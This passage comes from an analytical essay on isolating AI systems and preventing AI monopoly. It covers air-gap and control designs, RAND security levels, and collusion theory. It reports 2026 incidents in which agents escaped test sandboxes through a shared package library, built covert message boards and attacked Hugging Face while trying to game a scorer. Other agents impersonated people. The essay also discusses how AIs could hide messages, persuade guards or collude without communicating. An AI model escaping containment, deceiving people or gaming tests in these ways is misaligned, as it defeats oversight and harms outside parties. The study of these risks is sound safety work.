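Seven administrators control these levels. Five must agree to loosen the isolation, but three are enough to tighten it. Mickens and colleagues chose these numbers in case a model corrupted some administrators. A model would have to win over five to loosen its isolation, and also five to prevent a tightening, because any three who remained loyal could still act. The rule is riskier when AI systems are rivals, since anyone who won over three administrators of a competing system could have it shut down or destroyed.

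An overseer that connects to another computer identifies itself with a certificate from an AI regulator, so that the other side knows a potentially dangerous model is behind it. Overseers refuse connections from one another, to stop several models from improving themselves together. This is the closest the design comes to separating AI systems from each other, but it works only if the other system also runs on Guillotine, because a model on ordinary servers has no such certificate. Mickens and colleagues therefore want laws that require dangerous models to use the design, with in-person inspections and reduced legal liability for companies that comply.

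The design also depends on a detector that recognises when a model is misbehaving. Mickens and colleagues suggest several candidates but do not choose one. If the detector missed a slow, careful attempt to gain influence, the overseer would carry out the model's requests as usual.

### What an isolated system cannot do

A safety case is a structured argument that an AI system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe in a particular setting. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) rate the arguments that developers could use in a safety case. In an isolation argument, developers claim that the AI can affect the world only through a few intended channels and that it cannot cause an unacceptable outcome through them. For example, an air-gapped AI might interact only with a few trusted developers.

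They rate isolation strong on practicality, because a leading AI company could set it up within a year without fundamental research, and strong on maximum strength, meaning that at its best it could reduce the risk to an acceptable level without help from other arguments. The second rating depends on the claim about channels. Developers must show that the AI could not do serious harm through its few trusted contacts, and disconnecting a cable does not show this.

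Clymer and colleagues rate isolation weak on scalability, which measures how useful an AI can be before the argument stops applying to it. A moderate rating requires the argument to work for AI systems that automate at least half of all cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, in at least one of the ten largest economies. They say isolated systems cannot do this because most cognitive tasks require contact with the world. A heading in their appendix lists the rating as "moderate", but the explanation beneath it fits only "weak".

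An isolated system could still prove theorems, analyse documents that someone brought in, and write software and test it against copies of the tools it needs, but it could not answer customers, check today's prices, negotiate a contract or repair a live website. Its owner would therefore earn much less from it, which would slow the cycle in which revenue pays for more chips. The loss would be smallest for a company that uses its AI mainly to build better AI, since that research can continue behind the air gap.

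### RAND's security levels

The most detailed requirements for isolating AI systems come from work on preventing theft. The research organisation RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts and defined five security levels for a model's weights, based on which attackers each level should stop. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Demands on networks and storage | Demands on staff |
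|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Commercial security products; weights stay inside the organisation | Basic security training for new employees |
| 2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks | Weights only on servers; encryption whenever they move | Regular compulsory training and drills |
| 3 | Criminal groups and disloyal employees | Dedicated devices for weights; access only through software that makes copying difficult | A programme to detect insider threats; several people must approve sensitive access |
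| 4 | Most operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage; hardware limits on how fast data can leave | Occasional tests of employees' integrity |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network | Supervised access for everyone |

RAND also asks for independent layers of security, so that one failure does not expose the weights. It calls for two layers at level 3, four at level 4 and eight at level 5. In 2024 RAND judged that level 5 could not yet be achieved and would probably require help from national security agencies.

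A limit on outgoing data can stop one threat and not another. If a model's weights take up one terabyte and a link can send at most 100 kilobytes a second, copying the weights would take about 116 days. But the same link could carry more than 15,000 words of text every second, which is ample for an AI to give instructions or persuade someone. Some of RAND's experts thought such limits were extremely useful and would cause little inconvenience, while others thought they would not work and would severely hamper legitimate use.

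Even at level 5, RAND makes an exception for weights in production use, the copies that serve customers, and calls for more research on how to protect them to the same standard. This matters for the monopoly argument because a popular AI system might have many more copies serving customers than in isolated storage.

### A draft standard for level 5

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first draft of what level 5 would require, in March 2026. They belong to a non-profit task force whose technical group of about 100 people includes security engineers from leading AI companies. They want companies to be able to reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. They assume attackers equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion.

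Their main use case is a company close to fully automating AI research. They expect the value of the best models to come more and more from internal research and less from serving customers. If so, companies will lose less by isolating their most capable systems than the weak scalability rating suggests.

The whole network is air-gapped, but it can link several sites, including offices far from the data centre, through encrypted connections. Each connection passes through two encryption devices from different suppliers. The network contains weight enclaves, which are more tightly closed areas for the computers that handle the weights. Each enclave must fit in one building and can run only approved, digitally signed code. A physical limit on outgoing data protects the weights even if every other measure fails, and staff must carry larger transfers on encrypted drives.

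This could prevent a company from training one model across several sites, which normally requires constantly exchanging large amounts of data. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that sites might instead exchange updates once a day on physical drives. The same rule that prevents theft would also make it difficult for an AI system to combine the chips of several data centres, which is one way a system could outgrow its rivals.

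However, the air gap surrounds the company's network, not each AI system. A company could put all its models behind one air gap, where they would still share computing power. Separating them from one another would take further barriers inside it. The draft was written to defend against human attackers and has no measures specific to a model that works against its own developers, although Thiergart and colleagues say many of the same defences would help.

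Employees fall into five trust levels based on what they can access. Those in the highest levels are interviewed, as are people who know them, and the company may restrict what these employees do after leaving. Only those at the highest level may enter the most secure areas without an escort, and people must work there in pairs. The draft lists as an open question whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government powers.

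Current chips are not ready either. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the feature that keeps a model's data hidden from the host computer depends on the host's own processor. Commercial chips are also not designed to withstand physical attacks. Chip makers take years to add security features, so AI companies would have to request them well in advance.

### What still crosses an air gap

An AI system behind an air gap still needs software and data from outside. Attackers can hide material in its training data to change how it behaves, or in documents it reads later to mislead it. Thiergart and colleagues propose holding all incoming data in a separate area until it passes automated checks and human review. They admit that nobody can yet reliably detect material hidden by a skilled attacker.

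The results must also leave the isolated system for it to be useful. A program the AI wrote can do harm on any outside computer that runs it, and an image can contain a hidden message. People can check outputs only as long as they can understand them and keep up with the volume. Clymer and colleagues describe future systems that might produce thousands of pages of specialised research a day. If a system produced 3,000 pages a day and an expert could check 50, the operator would need 60 experts to read everything, and few people might be qualified.

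Knowledge can also leak without anyone copying a file. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) covers the techniques and know-how that improve AI systems. Unlike weights, these are spread over code, documents, messages and people's memories, and some can pass to a rival in a short conversation or through a glance at a screen. This weakens the worry that an air gap would keep a leading system's methods secret, since employees who carry ideas out might help the trailing systems catch up even if the weights never leave the building.

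Finally, a system's operators can be talked into helping it. Babcock and colleagues cite a role-playing experiment in which the AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky played an AI locked in a box. He persuaded people playing its guards to let him out, although they had money to gain by refusing. Others later repeated the result. These were informal games between people, so they show that a guard can give in to a persuasive human, but not how often a real AI would succeed.

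Babcock and colleagues concluded that above some level of intelligence, people should not hold two-way conversations with an AI they do not trust, and that above a higher level, they should handle even its log files with care. The strictest remedy is to accept only yes-or-no answers. Ten such answers can convey at most 1,024 messages, so the AI has very little room to persuade anyone, but it also cannot do most of what people want from an AI.

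A less restrictive remedy is to require the agreement of several people, as Guillotine does. If an AI has a 20% chance of persuading any one administrator, and each decides independently, it has about a 0.5% chance of persuading at least five out of seven. If its chance with each is 50%, that rises to about 23%. But administrators of the same system hear the same arguments and talk to one another. If any argument that convinced one of them would convince them all, seven administrators would be no safer than one, and an AI with a 20% chance of persuading one would have a 20% chance of persuading all seven.

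## The 2026 cases in which agents meant to be isolated reached outside systems

In 2026 several AI companies disclosed that their agents had reached outside systems during training or testing. In the largest case, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that stores AI models and datasets for other developers. Two detailed accounts came out on 26 August. One is OpenAI's technical report. The other, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), is an outside study of what the agents wrote to one another and why they acted as they did.

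Two of the three investigators work at METR and the third at Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free use of its models, worth about $400,000. They spent six days at its offices and relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to go through about 1,300 transcripts. OpenAI could remove confidential details from their text. Nearly all the transcripts date from 7 July or later, and the period the investigators studied ended on 13 July, so OpenAI is the main source for what happened before and after.

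### One service that the agents shared

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and use weaknesses in software. In each of its 898 tasks, an agent attacks a target program and proves it succeeded by retrieving a piece of data called a flag. OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full ability, so it switched off some of the safeguards used in its products.

OpenAI ran each agent in its own container and controlled the network separately. The agents had no direct internet access. Because they needed software packages, OpenAI ran an internal package library, Artifactory, which could fetch material from outside on their behalf. Many of the agents used the same login for it. According to Wijk and colleagues, Artifactory does not hide one user's activity from another, so an agent could notice others at work by looking at which packages they had fetched.

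Artifactory was a shared dependency, a service that several supposedly separate systems rely on. The containers separated the agents from one another, but all the agents could write to Artifactory, which had a connection to the outside.

### From a note to a message board

Agents first wrote a file to the package library on 20 April. The problem arose from training tasks that they could not complete as OpenAI intended. On 8 May an agent that could not reach documents it needed on Google Drive tried to get out through the library and failed. On 12 May another agent left a note in the library asking other agents to upload a file it was missing. Others found such notes the next day and added their own. The shared login already allowed agents to leave and read notes, so they could start a message board without bypassing any security controls. By 26 May they had used information from the board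 to reach the internet through the library.

OpenAI had several chances to step in. The cryptographer Matthew Green (2026) writes in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* that the team that first saw the board did nothing about it.

| Date | What OpenAI's staff found | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An agent using the message board, and forbidden internet access | Nothing, by Green's account |
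| 27 June | Suspicious activity inside the research network, which they traced to ExploitGym agents using the library as a message board | On-call staff advised that the test could go on |
| 5 July | The library had crashed under the agents' traffic, and agents had taken administrator control of it | Took it offline, rebuilt it, removed the shared login and resumed the tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual account activity | Began stopping the test about five and a half hours later |
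| 20 July | Hugging Face login details among the agents' files | Told Hugging Face and cut off the agents' outside access |

The June responders knew about the message board, but OpenAI says that in early July the leaders in charge of incident response did not understand that it existed or why it mattered. Their repair removed the shared login and closed the flaw the agents had used, but left all the agents connected to one library. The rebuilt library came online early on 6 July. About 47 hours later, agents had used it to reach the internet again, and by that afternoon they had a new message board.

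### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the tests that began around 8 July. Within a few hours of the first message on the main board, more than 50 of them had exchanged over a thousand messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent, and the internal model did most of the damage.

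Most of the agents that looked for a way to cheat had impossible tasks. The 198 tasks that no model has solved were 22% of the 898 tasks but 93% of those that agents discussed on the board. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to use the board when it gave them more time to work.

The two accounts differ on why the agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's report says they were looking for solutions to the test. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had worked out within hours how to produce the flags, but assumed in their written reasoning that an automated scorer would reject any flag obtained improperly. They broke in mainly to learn how the scorer worked. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had never built such a check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had. The investigators' explanation is more convincing because it follows the messages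 step by step. On either account, the agents were trying to pass a test and had no plan to gain computing power.

One agent nevertheless gained a good deal of influence over the rest. During its active periods it sent about 10% of all the assignments on the board. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, nine had received work that began with it, sometimes through intermediaries. It gained this influence within days, over agents with similar abilities, and did not need more chips than they had. Agents could still ignore an assignment, and at least one judged the attack malicious and stayed out.

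On 11 July agents began running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers. In under 13 hours they went from access to one server to administrator access across several clusters. They ran code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face caught and contained the attack on its own. It published a notice on 16 July and reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing whose agents were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, a week after the attack ended.

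On 19 July, in a separate test, agents of a different internal model found keys that the earlier agents had left in the package library. They used the keys to regain administrator control of the library, and agents went on to take over the cluster of computers around it. Babcock and colleagues had asked in 2016 for laboratories to restore a clean state after every test. Without a clean state, the second AI system could use the access the first had gained, even though the two never ran the same test.

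### The other disclosures

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic found three incidents involving six of 141,006 test runs, the earliest in April (quoted in Willison 2026). The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside testing partner had left the internet connected. Claude broke into the systems of real organisations as if they were part of the exercise. It attacked one company because the company's name matched the fictional name in the test. In the most serious incident, Claude uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 real systems ran it before automated scanners had it removed about an hour later.

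Six of 141,006 runs is about one in 23,500, but that rate does not measure how often barriers fail, because the six runs had no working barrier. The rate depends on how many of the other runs also had internet access.

Google and Meta have also disclosed test breaches. Green mentions that Google's Gemini model attacked some websites, and treats it as a mild case.

It would matter if one outside firm had run the tests in several of these cases. Anthropic does not name its partner. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, reports that OpenAI described incidents involving the testing firm Irregular and the UK AI Security Institute as separate from the Hugging Face attack. These statements connect Irregular with one of the incidents but do not establish that it was also Anthropic's partner. Any firm that tests models for several laboratories is a shared dependency. One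 wrong network setting there could connect rival companies' models to the internet at the same time, and could also let those models reach one another, however carefully each company had isolated its own machines. Anthropic's incidents show the risk of internet access with a single customer, because its isolation depended on how well its partner understood the arrangement.

During security tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, agents invented human identities and used them to manipulate people. The journalist Glyn Moody (2026) counts this among the cases in which agents evaded containment, but the Institute had deliberately left internet access on in the 122 runs concerned. The agents went beyond what the Institute had approved, but they did so over a connection it had given them, so the case is evidence about the agents' behaviour and provides little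 evidence about barriers.

Moody also describes OpenAI agents that took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board for solving tasks together. Some posed as the site's administrator. OpenAI seems to have known about this for months before it became public in September. The wiki served the same purpose as the package library had inside OpenAI, but the wiki belonged to someone else.

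### Weak barriers or capable agents

Some specialists think a better barrier would have held. In TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, the chief executive of Coder argues that poorly built sandboxes are easy to leave and that the incident would have gone very differently in a well-configured one. He recommends a public scheme that scores sandboxes on seven layers, including the agent's separation from its host computer, the records of its actions, and what it can communicate with. OpenAI's arrangement was weak on the last of these. Docker's *17,600 Actions* likewise treats the attack as a familiar question of how much authority to give a program that can run code and reach a network. Both companies have a commercial interest in this view, since Coder sells controlled environments for AI agents and Docker sells sandboxes.

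People with a less obvious stake also support this view. Willison quotes the security specialist Thomas Ptacek, who believes that even a freely available model from 2025, with suitable hacking software around it, could have escaped in this way. Ptacek thinks the case is surprising only to people who assumed that OpenAI's sandboxes were sounder. The evidence mostly supports him. OpenAI let many agents share a login, allowed a test to continue after its staff had found the message board, and, according to Green, rebuilt the library in July without repairing an operating-system flaw that had been public for weeks. On 9 July the network controls stopped one agent from reaching the internet directly, but it got out through the package library instead.

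Green notes that these agents, though in separate sandboxes, found a shared place to leave instructions that changed what other agents did. He argues that email, Slack or shared documents could serve the same purpose for personal AI agents that different people run. A harmful message could then spread like a computer worm, with each agent it took over passing it on to the next. He adds that nobody has seen such a message spread outside a laboratory.

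His argument is strongest on how reliably agents find shared places. OpenAI's repair of the library lasted two days, and the agents then got through using flaws its maker had not known about, so no administrator could have installed a fix beforehand. The argument is weaker as a prediction about unrelated agents. The agents on OpenAI's board ran on two models from one company, and most were stuck on the same kind of impossible task, so a stranger's offer of help was useful to them. An agent that books travel for one person has less reason to follow a note from an agent that does someone else's accounts.

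The practical question between the two positions is whether agents can be useful without sharing anything. OpenAI provided the package library because agents cannot do much programming without packages. It could have given each agent a private, fixed copy, which would have removed both the message board and the route out, but would also have limited the agents to the packages in that copy. Copies for thousands of agents would also have needed a lot of storage and constant updating.

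No case tested that kind of separation, because none of the systems was air-gapped. OpenAI's agents could use a service with an outside connection, and in the Anthropic and AI Security Institute cases the internet was available. The failures are therefore evidence that filtered networks and containers can fail, but not that an air gap would. Sourbut (2026) does point out in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* that attackers have sometimes breached air-gapped systems too.

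The cases also leave the monopoly question largely open, because no AI system tried to take over a rival. Sourbut distinguishes breaking into and out of systems, both of which AI agents have now done, from full escape, which he considers still hypothetical. That gap may be narrow, as Christiano and Wiblin (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, describe the attack as following almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover. Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, thinks the main differences were that the agents did not see people as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over completely. If he is right, the damage was limited mostly by the agents' aims, and a barrier also has to work against agents with worse ones.

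### What OpenAI changed

On 20 July OpenAI blocked outside access from the research environment, and it later removed the package library from it. By 23 July it had shut down every workload using the internal model's family and locked away the weights. Two days later it stopped all training and use of the model itself.

OpenAI's longer-term plan assumes that agents will sometimes break out of one layer. Risky code must run inside a virtual machine, with one set of network controls around that machine and an independent set around the whole cluster. Firewalls outside an agent's reach are meant to stop it from changing its own network limits. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the supporting services that agents can still use. Two agents had already gained full control inside their virtual machines on 9 July, so most of the improvement has to come from the network controls.

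OpenAI's plan bars high-risk workloads from reaching the internet, directly or through another system, but lets them use a service that stores copies of web pages when a task needs it. The workloads are therefore not air-gapped. Many agents share this service, as they did the package library, and it is safer than the library only if agents can neither write to it nor send requests onward through it.

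OpenAI now also has software read the agents' written reasoning for signs of cheating, sabotage or attempts to get around security. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of the software finding something worrying. If staff cannot show within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they should pause the work. OpenAI estimates that this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. In making this estimate, OpenAI assumes a quick response, but when an alert on 27 June led staff to the message board, they let the test continue. The pause rule is meant to prevent a repeat of that decision.

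Better behaviour from the models could make isolation less dependent on barriers. In early experiments, OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses for its coding product cut the tendency to attack outside infrastructure by more than 99%. OpenAI measured this with its own test, which it created after the incident.

Companies are also under pressure to give agents more access. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, from May 2026, says that a year earlier the company would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, but that such access had since become routine because it improved productivity. Anthropic accepts that wider access increases the possible damage from a failure, and expects safeguards to keep failures unlikely.

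In late September, about a month after OpenAI published its plan, it paused further training runs of its latest internal model. Green reports that an agent had contacted a chatbot outside the company, this time through one of the network's ordinary services. OpenAI was still putting the new controls in place when it described them in August, so the agent may have passed either an old barrier due for replacement or a new one.

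## Whether separated AI systems can still coordinate

AI systems on separate chips can still work together. Several could follow one plan and share the gains, and such a coalition would count as an AI monopoly. This is the reason to cut communication as well as divide the hardware. Without a communication channel, systems could not negotiate a plan, split up the work or promise one another a share, and agents like OpenAI's could not build a message board. But systems may not always need a channel to collude, meaning to act together against the purposes of the people who run them.

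### Drexler's conditions for collusion

In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025), the engineer Eric Drexler repeats an argument from his 2019 report on how AI might develop. He thinks people could get trustworthy answers from very capable AI systems without trusting any one of them, by having different systems propose and criticise answers. The usual objection is that the systems would collude to deceive their users. Drexler replies that such collusion depends on six conditions, most of which the designers control.

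| Condition | Collusion is easier if | Collusion is harder if | Does physical separation change it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of systems | few have to take part | many have to take part | Only by keeping one system from absorbing others |
| Effect of defectors | part of the group is enough | one defector ruins the plan | Not by itself |
| Similarity | the systems share histories and goals | they differ, or have opposing goals | No |
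| Communication | any two can exchange information | information flows through a few narrow channels | Yes, directly |
| Repetition | they meet repeatedly and see one another's actions | each makes one decision and sees little | Partly, since it hides what happens inside a barrier but not the effects outside |
| Shared knowledge | all of them know that these conditions hold | they lack information that matters for strategy | Partly, since training data may already contain it |

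The last column applies Drexler's list to separate machines, a case he does not discuss. Physical separation directly changes only communication between the systems. Developers determine during training how similar the systems are, and the number of systems needed for a conspiracy depends on what each one controls.

The number of systems matters much less if a few of them are enough to carry out a takeover. Suppose each system has a 50% chance of joining a conspiracy and decides independently. If there are three systems and the plan needs all of them, the chance that enough join is 12.5%. If there are ten and the plan needs all ten, the chance is 0.1%. But if any three of the ten are enough, it is 94.5%. Adding isolated systems therefore makes a takeover less likely only if no small group could carry one out.

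An air gap that cut a system off from people as well as from its rivals would also prevent it from reporting an invitation to conspire. The operators would have to keep a channel to people open.

Drexler thinks ordinary engineering already favours conditions that make collusion harder. Developers who want reliable answers will compare several different models and use others to look for mistakes, any of which might expose a deception. They can give each model only the information its task requires, and they can apply a fixed model to one problem after another, so that it decides each one separately without learning how the other systems responded.

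Drexler's argument mainly concerns systems that answer questions, and applies less to agents that buy, sell and act for themselves. He also claims only that some arrangements of AI systems resist collusion, which is enough for his purpose because a developer can choose one of them. Preventing an AI monopoly is harder because every group of systems powerful enough to take over would have to resist collusion, including groups whose owners had never thought about it.

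### Keeping a market of agents apart

A group of AI agents might become powerful without conspiring. In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind define AGI as a system that can do any task people routinely do. They argue that it may first arise in a network of agents, none of which is an AGI, and call this patchwork AGI.

The researchers give the example of a financial report. One agent receives the request and divides up the work. Another searches for market news and company filings, a third extracts the figures, and a fourth runs code to find trends. Together they can produce an analysis that none could produce alone. The researchers expect demand to create many such networks, because businesses will often choose a cheap specialist over an expensive general model. Common standards such as the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent already let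 agents connect to tools and to one another.

A patchwork AGI might also appear suddenly, for example when someone introduces a better program for distributing tasks among existing agents. People might not notice at first, because developers usually test models one at a time. If general capability arises this way, dividing the hardware does little to prevent it, because ten modest agents in separate data centres could combine their skills over an ordinary internet connection.

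Tomašev and colleagues therefore want the agents' market to operate apart from the open internet, real financial systems and critical infrastructure, which they call insulation. Agents would get outside data through approved gateways, and people would check their code, payments and messages before these affected anything outside. Firewalls would also divide the market internally. An agent in a section for running code, for instance, would have to send any request to an agent in a data section through a slow, monitored gateway. If one agent or group began to monopolise computing resources, automatic controls could quarantine it and cap its share.

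Unlike an isolated substrate, which surrounds one AI system, insulation surrounds a whole market whose agents still trade with each other. Keeping those agents from merging therefore depends mostly on the internal firewalls. The researchers do not expect any single safeguard to be enough, so they combine insulation with many other measures, including safety requirements for each agent, monitoring and regulation.

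*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) uses "permeability" for how far events inside a market of AI agents can affect the outside world, and the reverse. In a fully permeable market, agents take part in the human economy. A fully impermeable market would contain its own crises but would be useless, since agents have to deal with people and ordinary businesses to be worth anything. Partial barriers include a special currency for agents, with controls on exchanging it for ordinary money. The paper compares the danger of such crises with the "flash crash" of 2010, in which automated trading is thought to have set off a sudden collapse in share prices.

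*Distributional AGI Safety* describes the same conflict as the "leakage problem". The market is valuable because it can affect the world, but every channel that lets it do so could also let dangerous capabilities out. As at an air gap, human checks could fail because there is too much to review or because a system manipulates the reviewers. The paper offers no general solution, but suggests testing different designs, starting with narrow uses that are easy to control.

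Permeability also depends on the choices of everyone who deploys agents, so if one company cut off its own agents, the wider market would hardly change. Tomašev and colleagues expect a large, permeable agent economy to emerge by accident unless people coordinate to prevent it.

An AI system that trades can also gain an advantage over its rivals without getting past a barrier, so firewalls would not prevent this unless they also stopped trade. The same paper cites early research in which more capable AI assistants negotiated better deals for their users. If agents negotiated thousands of times a day, small advantages could add up, and the winner could spend the proceeds on more compute.

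### Would rival systems ally against people?

Some critics think that no arrangement of barriers and rivals will hold once AI systems are much more capable than people. Eliezer Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Nate Soares argue this in "What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?", a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They imagine a city of sociopaths governed by a few children. The sociopaths start out in warring factions, and the children reward anyone who reports a plot. This might work for a while, but the children would probably lose power once the sociopaths could take the treasure that paid for the rewards.

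Yudkowsky and Soares also see a dilemma in choosing AI systems to watch the others. The watchers must be capable enough to recognise every trick, but not so capable that people need to worry about the watchers betraying them. The pressure to collude would be greatest if people were using these systems to build a superintelligence that shared human goals. Systems with other goals would know they had no chance of gaining control once it was finished, so they would search hardest for an alliance just before then.

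In the analogy, the sociopaths can talk freely and reach the treasure. Separate hardware and power would put the treasure out of reach, and cutting communication would make plotting harder, so the analogy does not show that these barriers would fail. It does show that rivalry alone would be poor protection, since the systems could lose their reasons to compete as soon as they could take what they wanted.

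*A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*, a forum post, argues that misaligned AIs might ally even if they have nothing in common, instead of betraying one another as some people hope. A misaligned AI is one whose goals conflict with those of the people it should serve. The post compares such AIs to rival colonial powers that hated each other but cooperated to exploit the same native people. The powers shared a language of diplomacy and met constantly, while a local leader who tried to set them against each other met each only occasionally and did not understand their history. By the time one power had considered his offer, the other had made it a better one.

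On this account, powerful AI systems ally because they can negotiate with one another faster and more precisely than with anyone weaker. The argument supports separation, because the systems lose this advantage if they cannot communicate. It also suggests that people should not limit their own contact with AI systems while leaving those systems connected to one another.

The same post presents stronger arguments in which a barrier may not help:

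- Highly capable systems might reason in such similar ways that each could predict the others' decisions. If each knew that the others would join an alliance whenever it would join, they could all act on a deal that nobody had proposed.
- Systems that could inspect one another's code might verify each other's goals. They could then build a successor that pursued a weighted mixture of those goals and give it all their resources.
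- Systems whose messages people monitor might hide other messages in them, for example through slightly unusual wording.

Only the first of these works without a communication channel. It assumes that better reasoning makes systems more alike, which is a prediction about minds that do not yet exist. Even if the prediction is right, the systems would still have to choose the same plan and start it at the same time. Two suspects who know each other well may name the same café as their alibi without conferring, but they can do this because they share a past.

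AI systems need access to each other's code to inspect it, and they need visible messages to carry hidden ones. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a report on agents that work across organisations, cites an experiment in which agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4o developed simple signalling strategies of the kind that hidden collusion would need. It also warns developers against training agents to avoid detection by a monitor that reads their messages, because this would encourage them to find less visible ways to collude. Developers can avoid that problem by cutting a channel completely, but not by filtering it.

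Another reader of the post was more hopeful, arguing that misaligned systems would be at odds with one another, while systems partly aligned with people would have human interests in common and could form a coalition around them. He compared this to the Allies and the Axis in the Second World War. Whether the coalition would win depends on how many systems are partly aligned and how strong they are. Separation matters less if most systems are partly aligned.

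### Copies of one model

The prediction that similar minds will act alike is much more plausible for copies of one model than for different models. Two copies give the same output if they receive the same input and make the same random choices. If a developer ran one model in 20 isolated data centres, the copies could react in the same way to the same news without exchanging a message. The 20 systems might then behave like one system in Drexler's count.

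A simple game shows why copies might also cooperate deliberately. Two AI systems in separate rooms must each choose whether to keep quiet about a plot or report it. If both keep quiet, each gets 3 points. If both report it, each gets 1. If only one reports it, that system gets 5 and the other gets 0. Against an independent opponent, reporting scores more whatever the opponent does. But two exact copies in identical situations will make the same choice, so they will get either 3 points each or 1 point each. A copy that reasons this way will keep quiet.

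The copies need not be exact. Let q be the probability that the other system makes the same choice. Keeping quiet then earns 3q points on average and reporting earns q + 5(1−q), so keeping quiet is better if q is greater than 5/7, or about 71%. Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is rational, because one system's choice does not cause the other's. An AI system that considered only the consequences it caused would report the plot even against a copy of itself.

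Drexler accepts that copies are a special case, and that for some purposes operators should treat many copies as a single source of information, but he does not think this defeats his argument. Copies that cannot communicate cannot coordinate on anything that needs new shared knowledge, and without a shared clock they would find it hard to time their actions. An auditor can also save a copy's state and rerun it many times with small changes to see when it behaves deceptively. A system that cannot tell which run is real risks being caught each time it deceives. Drexler's most important point is that many tasks call for systems that are not copies, so a developer can choose a different model to check the work.

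These answers work best in a developer's own laboratory. An auditor cannot easily rewind an agent that is trading with other companies, and most agents have access to the time because their work requires it. Different models may also be more alike than they look, because developers train them on much of the same text. A rule giving every system its own hardware would therefore achieve little if the systems were all copies of one popular model.

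### How rivals can coordinate through prices

Competing firms can keep prices high without exchanging messages or making an agreement. Each firm avoids cutting its price because it expects its rivals to respond with cuts of their own. Economists have long studied this kind of coordination, which they call tacit collusion.

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, use a standard model of it. Two sellers charge a high price until one of them undercuts the other, after which both charge the competitive price for good. Let π_c be a seller's profit in each period at the high price, π_d its profit in the period when it undercuts, and π* its profit under competition. A seller values profit in the next period at δ times the same profit now, where δ is between 0 and 1. Undercutting does not pay if

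π_c/(1−δ) ≥ π_d + δ·π*/(1−δ)

This simplifies to

δ ≥ (π_d − π_c)/(π_d − π*)

Suppose the three profits are 10, 15 and 6. The seller then keeps the high price only if δ is at least 5/9, or about 0.56. With a δ of 0.9, keeping the high price is worth 100 in total and undercutting is worth 69. With a δ of 0.5, the values are 20 and 21, so the seller undercuts.

The calculation requires the sellers to be patient, to deal repeatedly and to see each other's prices, but they don't need to exchange messages. An air gap between their computers would make no difference if both could still see the prices, and a system that sells to the public has to show its prices.

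Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, showed that simple software can learn this by itself. They used Q-learning, in which a program keeps a table of how valuable each action seems in each situation. After every round it updates one entry:

new Q(s,a) = (1−α)·Q(s,a) + α·[π + δ·max Q(s′,a′)]

Here, s is the situation, defined by recent prices, a is the price the program chose, and π is the profit it made. The last term is the value of the best price in the next situation, s′, and α determines how quickly the program learns. If α is 0.1, δ is 0.9, the old entry is 50, the profit is 6 and the best next value is 60, the new entry is 51. The program usually picks the price with the highest value, but sometimes picks one at random to learn more about other prices.

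The economists ran 1,000 sessions for each set of conditions. Nobody told the programs to collude, and they could not communicate. They typically settled on prices somewhat below the monopoly level but well above the competitive level. When one program undercut the other, the other punished it with lower prices for a while and then gradually returned to the old price. Collusion weakened with more competitors but remained substantial with three or four. The programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn this, so it was doubtful that firms would see the same result in practice.

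Evidence from real firms comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) inferred which stations had adopted it from sudden changes in how they set prices. Adoption raised margins only at stations with local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them had adopted the software.

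An early working paper by Assad put the rise at 28% in two-station markets where both stations had adopted the software. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* gives about 36% for markets with two or three stations in the published study. The pattern fits tacit collusion, because one station cannot keep prices high alone. But the economists could see only the prices, not what the software had learned.

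### Language models that set prices

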